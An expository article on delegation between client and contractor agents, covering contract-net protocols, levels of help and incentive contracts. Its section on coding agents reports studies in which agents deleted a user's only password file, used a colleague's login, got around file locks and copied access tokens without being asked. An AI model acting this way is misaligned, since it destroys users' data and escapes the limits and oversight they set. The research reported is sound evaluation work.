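# Delegation between client and contractor agents: conflicts of goals and the choice of trustworthy contractors in contract nets

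## How a contract net hands out tasks, and what it takes on trust

Delegation means that one agent hands a task to another. An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses its own actions, whether a person, a company, a robot or a program. The client is the agent that hands over the task, and the contractor is the one that takes it on or offers to. For example, a homeowner with a leaking roof is a client. She describes the damage to several roofers, the interested ones name a price and a starting date, and she picks one. She cannot judge roofing work herself and will not be there to watch it. She wants the house to stay dry for years, while the roofer may mostly want to finish quickly and get paid.

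A contract net is a protocol, a fixed set of message types with rules for their use, that computers follow to assign tasks. The client announces a task, other agents send bids (offers to do it), and the client awards the task to one or more of the bidders. Smith (1980) set out the original version in *The Contract Net Protocol*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) restates it for agents built on language models, with the steps in the same order.

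### The protocol of 1980

Smith started with a network of processors, which he called nodes, with no shared memory and no central controller. Some nodes have tasks to give out and others are idle. The two groups have to find each other, which Smith called the connection problem. Davis and Smith (1981), in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, argue against having a single node assign all the work, because requests would reach that node faster than it could handle them and its failure would bring down the whole system. In a contract net every node can therefore give out tasks and take them on. Smith's word for the client is "manager", and a node is a manager or a contractor only with respect to a particular task.

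His worked example is a simulated network of sensors and processors, spread over a large area, that builds a map of vehicle traffic. While the network is setting itself up, nodes with computing power but no sensors look for sensor nodes to supply them with signal data. Node 25 is one of these clients. It broadcasts a task announcement, numbered contract 22-3-1, with four main slots:

- The *eligibility specification* lists the conditions that a node must meet before it may bid. Node 25 requires a sensor and a position inside area A.
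- The *task abstraction* is a short description, enough for a node to compare the task with others. Here it gives the task type, "signal", and node 25's own position, 47° north and 17° east.
- The *bid specification* lists what a bid must contain. Node 25 asks for the bidder's position and the name and type of each of its sensors.
- The *expiration time* is the deadline for bids, in this case 17:30 Greenwich time on 28 February 1979.

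Each node that receives the announcement checks the eligibility conditions against its own equipment and location. If it meets them, it ranks the task against the others whose announcements it has received. The application designer chooses the ranking rule. For the signal task the rule is distance, since a nearby client means fewer communication problems. Smith considered giving every task a single priority number but thought this insufficient in general, because nodes may rate importance differently and one scale may not be enough to measure it.

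The client judges a match differently. Node 25 needs sensors of several types that are well spread over its area, and it gains little from ten similar ones nearby. Smith considered it one of the protocol's advantages that it allows such differences. The contractor chooses among tasks by its own criterion, the client chooses among bids by another, and a contract is made only when both choices agree. So even in the original contract net the two parties had different preferences, but neither had any reason to mislead the other.

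A sensor node waits until just before the deadline of the nearest client it has heard from, in case a closer one turns up, and then bids. Node 42's bid to node 25 gives a position and lists three sensors, S1 and S2 of type S and T1 of type T. The bid is binding. In Smith's test system, CNET, only idle nodes may bid, and they send one bid at a time. A node may still have several bids outstanding and win several tasks at once, which it queues in order of arrival. Letting nodes refuse surplus awards would have required at least one acknowledgment for every award, so Smith kept bids binding to save messages.

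Node 25, the client, ranks bids as they come in and can award the contract before the deadline if it finds a satisfactory bid. If the deadline passes with no award, it may take the most acceptable bid so far or announce the task again, either immediately or after a wait. In the example, it sends node 42 an award message with instructions to supply data from S1 and S2, leaving T1 unused.

The contractor then does the work, sending interim reports with partial results and a final report with the completed result. It can pause after each interim report until the client tells it to continue. The client can stop the work at any time with a termination message, which also ends any subcontracts the contractor has given out.

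Those subcontracts are how the protocol builds a hierarchy. A contractor may split its task, announce the pieces and award them to other nodes, and for those pieces it is the client. Davis and Smith trace the chain through the traffic example. A monitor node, responsible for the overall map, contracts out maps of separate areas. Each area contractor contracts out the job of assembling related signals into groups, and each group contractor contracts with sensor nodes for the signals themselves. A node like 25 is therefore a client to its sensors and at the same time a contractor to the area node above it. (What the client at the top can still control once its contractor has passed the work on is a matter for the section on monitoring.)

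Smith added shortcuts. A client that has already identified a suitable node can send it a directed award without an announcement. The node may refuse, giving a reason. When the network is busy and announcements go unanswered, an idle node can advertise itself and wait for work. A client that gets no bids can ask for an immediate response, and nodes then reply that they are busy, that they are ineligible, or that they ranked the task low.

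Even when every node is honest, the protocol does not guarantee the best overall match. Davis and Smith give a case with two clients, A and B, and two bidders, X and Y. A rates X at 0.9 and Y at 0.8, while B rates X at 0.8 and Y at only 0.2. If A gets X, B is left with Y and the ratings add up to 1.1. Giving Y to A and X to B would raise the total to 1.6. Neither client can see this from its own bids, and exchanging enough information to see it might take more effort than the better match is worth. In Davis and Smith's few experiments, suboptimal matching did not seriously degrade performance.

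### The FIPA standard

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002), an association of companies and universities, later published a standard version of the contract net, which it describes as a minor modification of the original. The client sends a call for proposals (*cfp*) with a deadline, and each recipient answers with *propose* or *refuse*. The client then sends *accept-proposal* to the bidders it has chosen, which may be one, several or none, and *reject-proposal* to the rest. A contractor sends *inform* if it finishes the task and *failure* if it does not.

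| Step | Smith | FIPA |
|---|---|---|
| Client offers a task | task announcement | cfp |
| Agent offers to do it | bid | propose |
| Agent declines | silence, unless the client asks for a reply | refuse |
| Client chooses | award | accept-proposal |
| Client turns others down | no message | reject-proposal |
| Work is complete | final report | inform-done or inform-result |
| Work has failed | no message of its own | failure |
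| Client calls the work off | termination | cancel |

Under the FIPA rules, proposals are binding once the client accepts them, as Smith's bids were. The client automatically rejects late bids, whereas Smith thought they did no great harm, since at worst the client would end up with a less suitable contractor. Price was not a factor in the sensor network, but the FIPA standard lists it as what a client usually optimises, with speed and a fair spread of work as alternatives.

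The specification is, by its own description, a simple pattern that real applications will almost certainly have to elaborate. It explicitly leaves open what happens when a task is cancelled or an exchange ends abnormally.

### Where the client relies on the contractor's word

At four points in this procedure the client depends on someone else's honesty or on a rule that the protocol does not supply.

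The client must first trust that a bidder is eligible for the task. Each bidder checks its own eligibility, and the client receives only a bid, from which it infers that the bidder passed. Node 25 could compare the position in node 42's bid with the boundaries of area A, but node 42 reported that position itself. An agent without a working sensor could send the same message.

The description of ability in the bid is likewise the contractor's own statement about what it can do or has done. Node 42's list of sensors at least describes the present, but some bids include forecasts. In another announcement, Davis and Smith ask bidders for the estimated completion time of a signal-processing job. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* restates the contract net for language-model agents, and its bids contain estimated completion time, confidence and resource needs. Nobody can check a forecast when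 the contract is awarded, and even a bidder that made it in good faith may be wrong.

Smith says only that the definition of a "satisfactory" bid depends on the task, which leaves the application's designer to write the procedure that ranks bids. Bidders can state in their bids that they would need something extra from the client, such as a piece of code. If the designer writes no ranking procedure, CNET defaults to the bidder that asks for the least, with ties going to the first bidder. This is a sensible way to save messages when nodes cooperate, but if agents compete for work, it would favour a bidder that claims to need nothing, whether or not the claim is true.

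Finally, the client may take the result itself on trust. When a report arrives, CNET by default adds its contents to the client's stored results. A designer can write a procedure that tests them first, but the protocol does not require one. The FIPA version allows even less evidence, because a contractor may end the exchange with *inform-done*, which indicates only that the task is finished. In the traffic example, a false signal report from the bottom level could pass through the group and area contractors into the final map, with each node passing on in good faith what it had received.

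Smith suggests that a client loosen its eligibility conditions if every node replies that it is ineligible. Bidders that preferred easier terms could get them by all claiming to be ineligible, though no node in his network had a reason to do so.

Smith planned for contractors that break down. The client can detect the failure, announce the task again and award it to another node. This works when a contractor goes silent, but not when it sends a plausible but worthless result on time. The protocol also gives the client no running record of how each contractor has performed. CNET keeps recently completed contracts for a while, but it does so to recover if a manager fails. A designer could write past performance into the bid-ranking procedure, and the later trust-based versions do roughly this.

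Davis and Smith assumed cooperation deliberately, and said so. They were building a system from nothing, for a single task, and could choose all its hardware and software with cooperation in mind. They were asking how systems "perfectly willing to accommodate one another" could work as a team. They contrast this with networks that connect machines already doing separate jobs, where they note that the conflicts are sociological and political as well as technical. In the system they had in mind, a false bid would almost certainly be a malfunction, because a sensor node gained nothing by winning a contract it could not carry out, and the same designer had written the procedures for both contractor and client.

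### Bidders with different owners

The assumption fails once the nodes belong to different people. Sandholm (1993) applied the contract net to that setting in TRACONET, a system in which the delivery dispatch centres of different companies trade jobs. Each centre has its own trucks and deliveries, and their areas overlap, so one company's truck may pass close to another's customer. Sandholm observed that the agents in the original sensor network had been "totally cooperative", and that the earlier work had no formal model for deciding when to announce, what to bid or whom to choose. He supplied one based on marginal cost, the change in a centre's total costs when it gains or loses a set of deliveries.

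Let *C* be the deliveries that a centre currently has and *f* the cost of the cheapest set of routes that covers a given set of deliveries. In the simplest case, where the centre ignores any bids of its own that are still pending, the two quantities that matter for a set of deliveries *T* are

saving from giving *T* away = *f*(*C*) − *f*(*C* without *T*)

cost of taking *T* on = *f*(*C* with *T* added) − *f*(*C*)

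A client announces *T* with a maximum price equal to its estimated saving. Each centre that receives the announcement works out its own cost of taking *T* on, and bids that cost only if it is below the maximum. The client checks that the lowest bid is still below its saving, awards *T* to that bidder, and tells the other bidders that their bids no longer bind them. Deliveries should therefore move only when another centre can make them for less, and a price between the contractor's cost and the client's saving leaves both companies better off, even if neither cares about the other's profits.

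The estimates are rough in practice. Computing the cheapest routes exactly takes too long, so the centres used approximations, and they priced each bid as if none of their other pending bids would win. Since bids were binding, a centre sometimes had to accept an award at a loss. Sandholm tested the system on a week of real vehicle and delivery data from five centres around Finland, three owned by one company and two by another. He reports considerable savings in transport costs.

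In those tests the price of each contract was halfway between the client's maximum and the winning bid. Suppose a client would save 100 by giving away a delivery, and another centre could make the delivery for 60. An honest bid of 60 sets the price at 80, and each side gains 20. If the bidder instead claims that its cost is 90, the price becomes 95, and it gains 35 while the client gains 5. A rival that bid 70 would win the contract instead, so competition limits how far a bidder can exaggerate. Sandholm remarks that paying the winner its bid would be closer to real contracting between competitors. Under that rule, however, an honest bidder earns nothing above its costs, so any bidder that wants a profit will add a margin. Although the payment rule gave them no reason to, TRACONET's agents bid their calculated costs because their programmer had them do so.

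A low bid also doesn't show that the trucks will arrive. Sandholm's clients choose contractors on cost alone, which is reasonable if every centre makes the deliveries it wins. If some contractors are unreliable, the lowest bid may come from the one that plans to do the least work.

In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), language-model agents bidding in a simulated freelance market are explicitly told to maximise their own total earnings. They can bid on up to five jobs per round, above or below the reference budget, and they know that clients weigh both price and reputation. In the main experiments, a winning agent receives its full bid price, and only some variants tie payment to performance. This raises the problem of effort that the client cannot observe, or hidden effort, which the section on self-interested contractors discusses.

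Smith could also take for granted that his nodes could all send messages to one another from the start, which is not true of agents in an open network. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026), a proposal for naming and finding agents across the internet, notes that the contract net does not specify how a client discovers potential contractors. Once strangers can answer an announcement, the client also needs to know what evidence supports their claims. According to *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026), existing agent protocols do not adequately separate self-reported claims of ability from attested ones, which a third party has checked and vouches for. A later section covers false bids.

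### Ability, willingness, trust and reputation

A client that cannot assume honesty has to judge its bidders, and the literature on doing so depends on a few distinctions.

*Ability* is how well a contractor can do a given kind of task when it tries. It depends on the kind of task as much as on the contractor, since a roofer who is excellent with slate may be bad at flat roofs. *Willingness* is how much effort and persistence the contractor will put in. A contractor can have one without the other, so a skilled roofer with a better-paid job across town may do worse work than a mediocre one with an empty calendar. A homeowner who sees only a leak in November may be unable to tell whether the roofer lacked ability or willingness. The difference matters because training might help with a lack of ability, and a different payment scheme with a lack of willingness.

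A *trust estimate* is the client's estimate of the probability that a given contractor will complete a given task. It accounts for the contractor's ability and willingness, as well as bad luck. The estimate can be wrong, and it may differ from one task to the next for the same contractor. A trust estimate of 0.9 for node 42 would mean that node 25 expects it to deliver the data in about nine out of ten contracts of this kind.

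*Reputation* is an estimate of a contractor built from other agents' reports. The homeowner uses it when she asks her neighbours about a roofer. If she has hired him before, she can also draw on her own experience, which her neighbours cannot distort but which usually covers only one or two roofs. Reputation gives her more cases to go on, but it makes her judgment depend on whether her neighbours tell the truth.

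## Conflicts with a contractor that is trying to help

An able, willing and honest contractor can still do something the client did not want. Suppose a manager in Rome has a meeting in Milan at eleven on Tuesday and asks her assistant to buy her a ticket for the 8:00 flight that day. The assistant finds out that the 8:00 is often late. He could buy the ticket anyway, buy one for an earlier flight, or ask her what to do, and any of these might annoy her.

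A client and a contractor can disagree because the contractor is trying to help more, or better, than the client asked. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this a collaborative conflict in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, a 1999 symposium paper.

### Delegation and adoption

Falcone and Castelfranchi define a task as a pair, τ = (α, *g*), where α is an action and *g* is the goal, the state of the world it should bring about. For the assistant, α is buying a ticket for the 8:00 flight, and *g* is that the manager has a seat that gets her to Milan in time. A client that delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and one that delegates a result also delegates at least one action that will produce it, perhaps without knowing which.

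In delegation, the client includes another agent's action in its own plan. Adoption is the contractor's side of the same relation. The contractor takes on a goal because the client has it, and keeps it only as long as the client does. If the manager cancels her trip, an assistant who has adopted her goal stops looking for flights.

Weak delegation needs no agreement, and the contractor may not know about it. Suppose a colleague emails the whole team every Friday with a list of flights that still have cheap seats, and the manager plans around his email. She wants the list, believes he can make it, believes he will make it in time, and prefers to get it this way. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat those four attitudes as trust. When she decides to rely on him, she adds two more, the aim of getting the list through him and the aim of not making it herself. If he goes on holiday, her plan fails,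 but he has not broken a promise because he never agreed to send her the list.

Strict delegation rests on an explicit agreement, or contract. Beforehand, the client must want the task done, believe that the contractor can do it and prefer to leave it to the contractor, which must also believe that it can do the task. Once they have agreed, ten conditions must hold as mutual beliefs, meaning that both parties believe them and each knows that the other does:

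- The client wants the task done, believes that the contractor can do it and will do it in time, prefers to get it done through the contractor, aims to do so, and aims not to do it itself.
- The contractor believes that it can do the task, believes that the client wants it done, has committed itself to the client to do it, and intends to do it for the client.

An award in a contract net can create an agreement of this kind. The client learns from the bid that the contractor considers itself able to do the task, and the contractor learns from the award that the client is now relying on it. But none of the ten conditions concerns how the contractor will do the task, so the two parties can meet all of them and still disagree about the method.

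### How much the client leaves open

In closed delegation, the client specifies the task completely and expects the contractor only to carry out one or more elementary actions. The manager would name the flight, the fare, the seat and the website. In open delegation, she specifies only part of the task, or just the result, such as "get me to Milan by eleven on Tuesday". Most requests fall in between. A conditional request can also be open. With "if the 8:00 has sold out, book the 7:00", the assistant can look up the condition, but with "change the booking if you need to", he has to decide what counts as a need.

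Clients delegate openly to save effort, because they lack the know-how, or because they do not know what conditions the contractor will face. Falcone and Castelfranchi put more weight on the last reason. On Friday, for example, the manager cannot know which flights will have seats on Monday. Some openness is unavoidable, because even an agent with complete instructions has to monitor and adjust its actions.

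An open task also includes work such as searching for a plan and choosing between alternatives, so the client has to trust the contractor's planning as well as its execution. A client who trusts only the execution can do the planning herself.

In a large system, nobody may know the whole plan, as in the chain of subcontracts in Davis and Smith's traffic network. The client does not see the steps the contractor has chosen, and the contractor does not see the rest of the client's plan. Falcone and Castelfranchi regard this as a source of flexibility, since at least one agent still knows each part of the plan. But it also means that a contractor that wants to do more than its own part has to guess what the other parts are.

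The client must also settle who checks the result. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four possibilities:

- The contractor checks its own work, as when the assistant compares the confirmation with the manager's request.
- A third agent checks it, perhaps a clerk in the accounts department.
- Nobody checks it, and the manager finds out at the gate.
- The client keeps the check for herself and reads the confirmation.

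The contractor has more autonomy when the client specifies less of the task and leaves more decisions to the contractor. It also has more when the client stops checking the work or leaves the checking to the contractor. A manager who wants to limit her assistant's autonomy can give him more detailed instructions, or she can leave them open and read every confirmation. (The section on monitoring covers checks during the work.) Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish this kind of autonomy from autonomy as self-sufficiency. An assistant with a company card depends on the manager less than one who has to borrow hers, even if both follow the same instructions.

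### Levels of help

Falcone and Castelfranchi classify what a contractor does by how it compares with what the client delegated.

| Level | What the contractor does | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-help | Achieves only part of the task | Reserves a seat on the 8:00 but does not buy the ticket |
| Literal help | Does exactly what the client delegated | Buys the ticket for the 8:00 |
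| Overhelp | Does the task and more, without changing the client's plan | Buys the ticket and books a taxi from the airport to the meeting |
| Critical help | Achieves the results that matter by a different action | Buys a ticket for a 7:30 flight with another airline, because the 8:00 is often late |
| Critical overhelp | Changes the action and also does more | Buys the 7:30 ticket and books the taxi |
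| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest that the client had not considered, instead of the task | Sees that she has a hospital appointment that morning, buys no ticket and moves the meeting to a video call |

Cantucci, Falcone and Marini (2024), in *Redefining User Expectations*, add critical sub-help, in which the contractor changes the action and achieves only part of the task. For example, the assistant might reserve a seat on the 7:30 without paying for it.

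Sometimes the request itself is flawed. The 8:00 flight may not run on Tuesdays, it may conflict with something else the manager wants, or there may be a better way to travel that she doesn't know about. The contractor needs some idea of the client's wider plan to notice these problems. Hyper-critical help requires the most knowledge of that plan, and literal help none, because a hyper-critical assistant acts as if he understood the manager's interests better than she did when she made the request.

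Whether the 7:30 is critical help or a plain mistake depends on the manager's goal. If she only wants to be in Milan by eleven, the 7:30 will do. But if she chose the 8:00 to talk to a customer who will be on it, the assistant has spoiled her plan, and he could not have known her reason from her request.

### Why a client may object, and what entitlement settles

Overhelp and critical help always involve a formal conflict, because the contractor does something other than the action the client aimed for. Most of these conflicts disappear quickly, as when the manager sees that she has a taxi and is pleased. Falcone and Castelfranchi give several reasons why she might not be pleased.

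One cause of conflict is lack of coordination. The manager's hosts in Milan have sent a driver to meet the 8:00 flight, so the taxi is a waste of money. If she takes the 7:30, the driver will come at the wrong time. The assistant could not know this, because the manager had delegated only one step of her plan.

She may also disagree with the assistant about what the new action will achieve. He believes the 7:30 will get her to the meeting with time to spare, but she knows that it lands at Malpensa, well outside the city, and that the motorway is slow at that hour.

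Or she may object that the decision was not his to make. Even if moving the meeting to a video call is best for her, she could be angry that her assistant did it without asking. Falcone and Castelfranchi acknowledge that this objection, which concerns role and status, goes beyond their analysis of plans. They add that serious conflicts over initiative are especially likely in organisations and between people in different roles. A blanket ban on stepping outside one's role would also have drawbacks. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2002), in *Conflicts within and for Collaboration*, describe rule-breaking that serves the organisation and consider it very important to how organisations develop.

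Many of these conflicts never arise because the client has already entitled the contractor to take the initiative. In this theory, entitlement means both parties know that the client is committed not to oppose a certain action or be surprised by it. The manager can grant it explicitly ("any flight that lands before ten is fine"), or it may be implicit in how the two have worked together for years. Her assistant can then book the 7:30 flight without asking, and she can't complain that he overstepped.

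Entitlement deals with the objection about roles much better than with the others. An assistant who was entitled to change the flight can still strand the driver by changing it. Entitlement also fails if the client and the assistant have different ideas of what the client has permitted, since both have to know about the entitlement.

The contractor can also propose a change instead of making it. The pause after an interim report in Smith's protocol would be a good time to do so. But each proposal takes up some of the attention that the client was trying to save by delegating.

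### Usefulness against predictability

Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that clients face a trade-off. The better an agent is at solving problems and making its own choices, the less quickly and passively it obeys, and the more likely it is to deliver something the client didn't expect. Initiative makes a contractor less predictable almost by definition. Whether it also makes the contractor more useful depends on how well the contractor guesses what the client needs, and the 1999 paper reports no experiment on this.

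In *Effects of Robot's Adaptive Autonomy on Users Experience in a Museum Scenario*, Cantucci, Marini and Falcone report a study with 84 visitors to the Palazzo delle Esposizioni, an exhibition venue in Rome. A humanoid robot called Nao asked each visitor for their favourite and least favourite periods of art, and how many other people they could tolerate in a room. It then guided them through two virtual tours on a screen. For the literal tour, it chose the most relevant works from the favourite period. For the critical tour, it weighed the relevance of works against simulated crowding in the rooms where they hung, and it could include works from other periods. The order of the tours varied between visitors.

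On a scale from 1 to 5, visitors rated the critical tour itself higher (3.52 against 3.17) but the robot's behaviour lower (3.48 against 3.82). This roughly matches the theory's prediction that they would like the result better but the robot's way of choosing it less.

The gain in usefulness is less certain than the averages suggest. In a follow-up test it was statistically significant only among visitors who had the critical tour first, although the paper's discussion describes it as independent of the order. The wording of the question about behaviour is also a problem. Visitors rated how satisfied they were with the robot's choice "compared to the artistic habits you expressed", which comes close to rating whether the robot did as they had told it. Little was at stake, because visitors took the virtual tour on their way out of the museum and a surprise could not disrupt any later steps.

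### Language-model agents that do more than asked

More evidence now comes from coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Users give them open-ended tasks along with this access, so an extra step meant to help can do damage.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent carrying out a task in a way the user had not expected, for instance by going beyond the request or acting without approval. People choose what to post about, so these counts do not show how common such failures are. In a follow-up study of 73 experienced users, participants thought the failures they considered most severe were also the hardest to notice. Being entitled to object to a step doesn't help a client who never sees it. Mittal and colleagues also cite research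 by Pochampally and others in which users often felt regret when an agent overstepped its authority, even if they rated the final output a success. The museum visitors reacted similarly, but more mildly.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested the effect of permission more directly. They call an action overeager if the user's request does not authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changes something on the machine or reads a file marked as sensitive. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. In the run they illustrate, three of the four commercial and open-source agents they tried deleted the passwords.

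For 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of the request that differed only in whether a block of text stated what the user consented to. They ran three models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent:

| Model | Runs that overstepped, consent stated | Runs that overstepped, consent not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

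Stating the limits of the task in advance therefore made a large difference in these scenarios, which Qu and colleagues had picked by hand. But when they also varied the wording, the files and other features at random, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

The software around the model also affected how often it overstepped. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an agent that asks before it continues. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks (74.8% against 69.9% across the models run in both), although its figures leave out runs that timed out. If that held generally, clients could have more predictable contractors with almost no loss of usefulness, and the trade-off would be much milder than Falcone and Castelfranchi feared.

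OpenHands' habit of asking is evidently not enough to protect users in every setting. In *SNARE*, a follow-up by much of the same team, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 20 combinations of agent and model on 10,000 harmless tasks, and 19.51% of the runs overstepped. OpenHands with the model GLM-5 had the highest rate, 57.2%. These rates don't estimate everyday behaviour, because the researchers added mild pressure to each task and steered the testing towards scenarios that had already caused trouble. They also used some different models and counted any unrequested addition or deletion of files as overstepping. It is unclear which of these changes removed OpenHands' advantage.

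Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, wanted test conditions closer to ordinary work. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had another language model play the user for up to three more exchanges. They tried three situations on each of three recent models, for 900 runs in all. On average the models scored between 1.38 and 1.53 for overeagerness on a scale from 1 to 10, and roughly seven runs in ten got the lowest score. Serious overreach was rare, but the situations produced different kinds of it:

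- In one, the user asked only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, treated such questions as instructions to change something about twice as often as the next model. The manager's assistant would be doing the same if she asked whether the 8:00 had any seats left and he bought one.
- In another, the system rejected the agent's own login while a colleague's valid login sat in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100. This is overstepping a role in a very literal sense, since the agent acts under someone else's name.
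- In the third, the agent needed to edit a file that was locked against changes. After the researchers added a written rule against getting around such locks, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely. Kimi K3 still did it in some runs.

So an explicit prohibition settled the matter for two models but not for the third. Under the 1999 theory, some of the cases with questions would not count as collaborative conflicts, because the agent may have misread the request. Its behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish a misreading from a conflict.

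Developers have reported similar behaviour in real use. Lim and Neo cite OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol copying access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had only asked it to keep the job alive.

An agent that is unsure of its limits could ask, but *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks with missing information, finds that agents seldom ask when the unclear part is a constraint, and that unclear constraints make them less likely to comply. It advises users to state, before delegating, which data the agent may use, which operations it may perform, which changes need approval, and whether they want a diagnosis, a proposed change or a completed change. This amounts to writing down the contractor's entitlement, although the benchmark did not test whether the advice works.

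In this theory, the contractor always departs from the request for the client's sake. *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2000) explicitly excludes conflicts caused by misunderstanding, by the helper's personal interest, or by disagreement over who monitors the work. Personal interest is the hardest of these to exclude in practice, because the client may be unable to tell it from help. An assistant who earned a commission from the other airline might also book the 7:30, and could truthfully explain that the 8:00 is often late.

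## Contractors that pursue their own interest

Most contractors who work for money have some interest of their own, like the assistant with his commission. The roofer's wish for an easy job need not by itself harm the homeowner. If she knew what a careful repair would cost him and could watch him work, she could pay him that amount for careful work and nothing otherwise.

She loses money because of two gaps in what she knows. Before the award, she does not know the roofer's ability or his costs, so she may hire the wrong roofer or overpay the right one. After the award, she cannot see how much effort he makes, so if the roof leaks he can blame a storm. Economists call the first problem adverse selection, or hidden ability, and the second moral hazard, or hidden effort.

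Kraus (1996), in *An overview of incentive contracting*, adapted economists' work on incentive contracts to automated agents. Unlike Smith's nodes and Sandholm's dispatch centres, her contractors choose how hard to work, and her clients want to influence that choice without having to monitor them.

### Paying for effort that the client cannot see

Suppose the repair is worth 100 to the homeowner if the roof stays dry through the winter, and nothing if it leaks. Careful work costs the roofer 20 and succeeds with probability 0.9. Quick work costs him 5 and succeeds with probability 0.5. She cannot tell which he did, but by spring she will know whether the roof leaked. So she offers to pay him *p* only if it stays dry.

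To get careful work, her offer has to meet two conditions. The roofer must expect to earn at least as much from careful work as from quick work:

0.9*p* − 20 ≥ 0.5*p* − 5, which gives *p* ≥ 37.5

He must also prefer the job to no job. If he would otherwise earn nothing, this means

0.9*p* − 20 ≥ 0, which gives *p* ≥ 22.2

Economists call the first condition incentive compatibility and the second individual rationality. A payment of 37.5 satisfies both if we assume that an indifferent roofer does what the homeowner prefers. The homeowner then expects 0.9 × (100 − 37.5) = 56.25.

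She could instead settle for quick work. A payment of 10 on success just covers the roofer's cost of 5, and she expects 0.5 × (100 − 10) = 45. Careful work is therefore worth buying here, but if a dry roof were worth less than about 72 to her, she would do better to pay 10 and accept the risk. The extra value of careful work exceeds its extra cost for any roof worth over 37.5, so for roofs worth between 37.5 and about 72, she settles for a worse repair only because she cannot see how carefully the roofer works.

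*Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026), which applies this theory to control engineering, describes the calculation in the same order. The client first finds the cheapest contract that will produce high effort, then checks whether that effort is worth the price.

If the homeowner could watch the roofer, she would pay him 20 for careful work and expect to gain 70. Because she can't, she loses 13.75 of that to him as profit. She could get it back if he agreed to pay her when the roof leaks. For example, he could receive 23.75 if it stays dry and owe her 13.75 if it doesn't. The difference between the two payments is still 37.5, so he still has reason to work carefully. His expected profit is now zero and she again expects 70, but many roofers would refuse to sign such a contract.

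### Kraus's cases

The right contract depends on what each side knows and on how often they meet. Kraus separates these cases:

| Situation | Contract |
|---|---|
| Both sides know everything relevant except that the client cannot see the effort, and luck plays no part | Pay only for the result that the preferred effort would produce |
| Luck affects the result, and neither side knows in advance how | Set a payment for each possible result |
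| The contractor knows something that the client does not | Offer a menu of contracts and let the contractor choose |
| The two sides deal with each other repeatedly | Keep to good terms until the total results fall too low |
| Several contractors compete for the task or share it | Choose by their reports, or tie each one's payment to the others' results |

Her running example has two companies whose robots collect garbage in neighbouring cities. A robot from one company has garbage to collect far from its colleagues, so it offers the job to a robot from the other. In the simplest version, the amount collected depends only on whether the contractor's effort is low, medium or high. Medium effort is the most profitable for the client, so it offers a forcing contract, which pays 3⅓ for the amount that medium effort would yield and nothing for any other amount. The client doesn't need to monitor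 the contractor, because the amount collected would reveal any slacking. High effort would require a payment of 10 under Kraus's formula for the contractor's preferences, so the client doesn't ask for it.

When luck also affects the result, a poor result no longer proves that the contractor was lazy, because the garbage may have been scattered. In Kraus's second version, the result is worth either 8 or 10. High effort costs the contractor 2 and produces the better result seven times in eight, while low effort costs 1 and produces it one time in four. In Kraus's solution, the client keeps a fixed 6.75 and the contractor gets the rest, either 1.25 or 3.25. The contractor now receives the whole benefit of extra effort, so it works hard. It expects to earn 1 after costs, as much as it could earn elsewhere, compared with 0.75 for low effort. The client does as well as if it could see the effort.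 For the roof, the same rule would guarantee the homeowner 70, but the roofer would have to pay her 70 whenever it leaked.

Hidden ability makes the problem worse. Suppose half the roofers in town are slow, and careful work costs them 30 instead of 20. A slow roofer would still accept the offer of 37.5, but he would earn more from quick work (13.75) than from careful work (3.75). The homeowner expects 56.25 from a fast roofer and 31.25 from a slow one, or 43.75 on average. She would now do better to offer everyone 10 and expect 45, so the fast roofers do quick work too. Kraus's remedy is a menu of contracts, designed so that each type of contractor does best by choosing the one meant for it. (The section on honest reports explains how such payments work.)

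A contractor's private knowledge can also help the client. In another version of the garbage example, the contractor signs, then learns how the garbage is spread, and then decides how hard to work. It can therefore avoid effort that would make no difference. The client pays less as a result, and its expected profit rises from 6.75 to 7.125. If the contractor may also withdraw after learning how the garbage is spread, the client's expected profit drops to 6.875, because the client has to pay enough to keep the contractor from withdrawing whatever it learns.

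When several contractors share a task, the client may see only the combined result, as when two robots empty their garbage into the same truck. The client can then pay both robots if the truck holds the agreed amount and neither if it doesn't. If the client can see each robot's result separately, it can hold a contest and pay the winner more. Both robots then work harder, although in a fair contest each still wins half the time.

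### When payment for results fails

Payment for results works only if both sides can check the result. The homeowner has to wait until spring to learn whether the roof leaks, and for some jobs nobody ever learns how good the work was. Suppose she instead pays after an inspection, which careful work passes with probability 0.9 and quick work with probability 0.8. The first condition is now 0.9*p* − 20 ≥ 0.8*p* − 5, so the payment must be at least 150, more than the dry roof is worth to her. The contractor also depends on the client's honesty. If the homeowner alone decides whether the roof leaked, she can avoid paying by saying that it did. Kraus has the client pay after the work, and notes that a one-off contract may need outside enforcement, such as making the client's owner liable to the contractor's owner.

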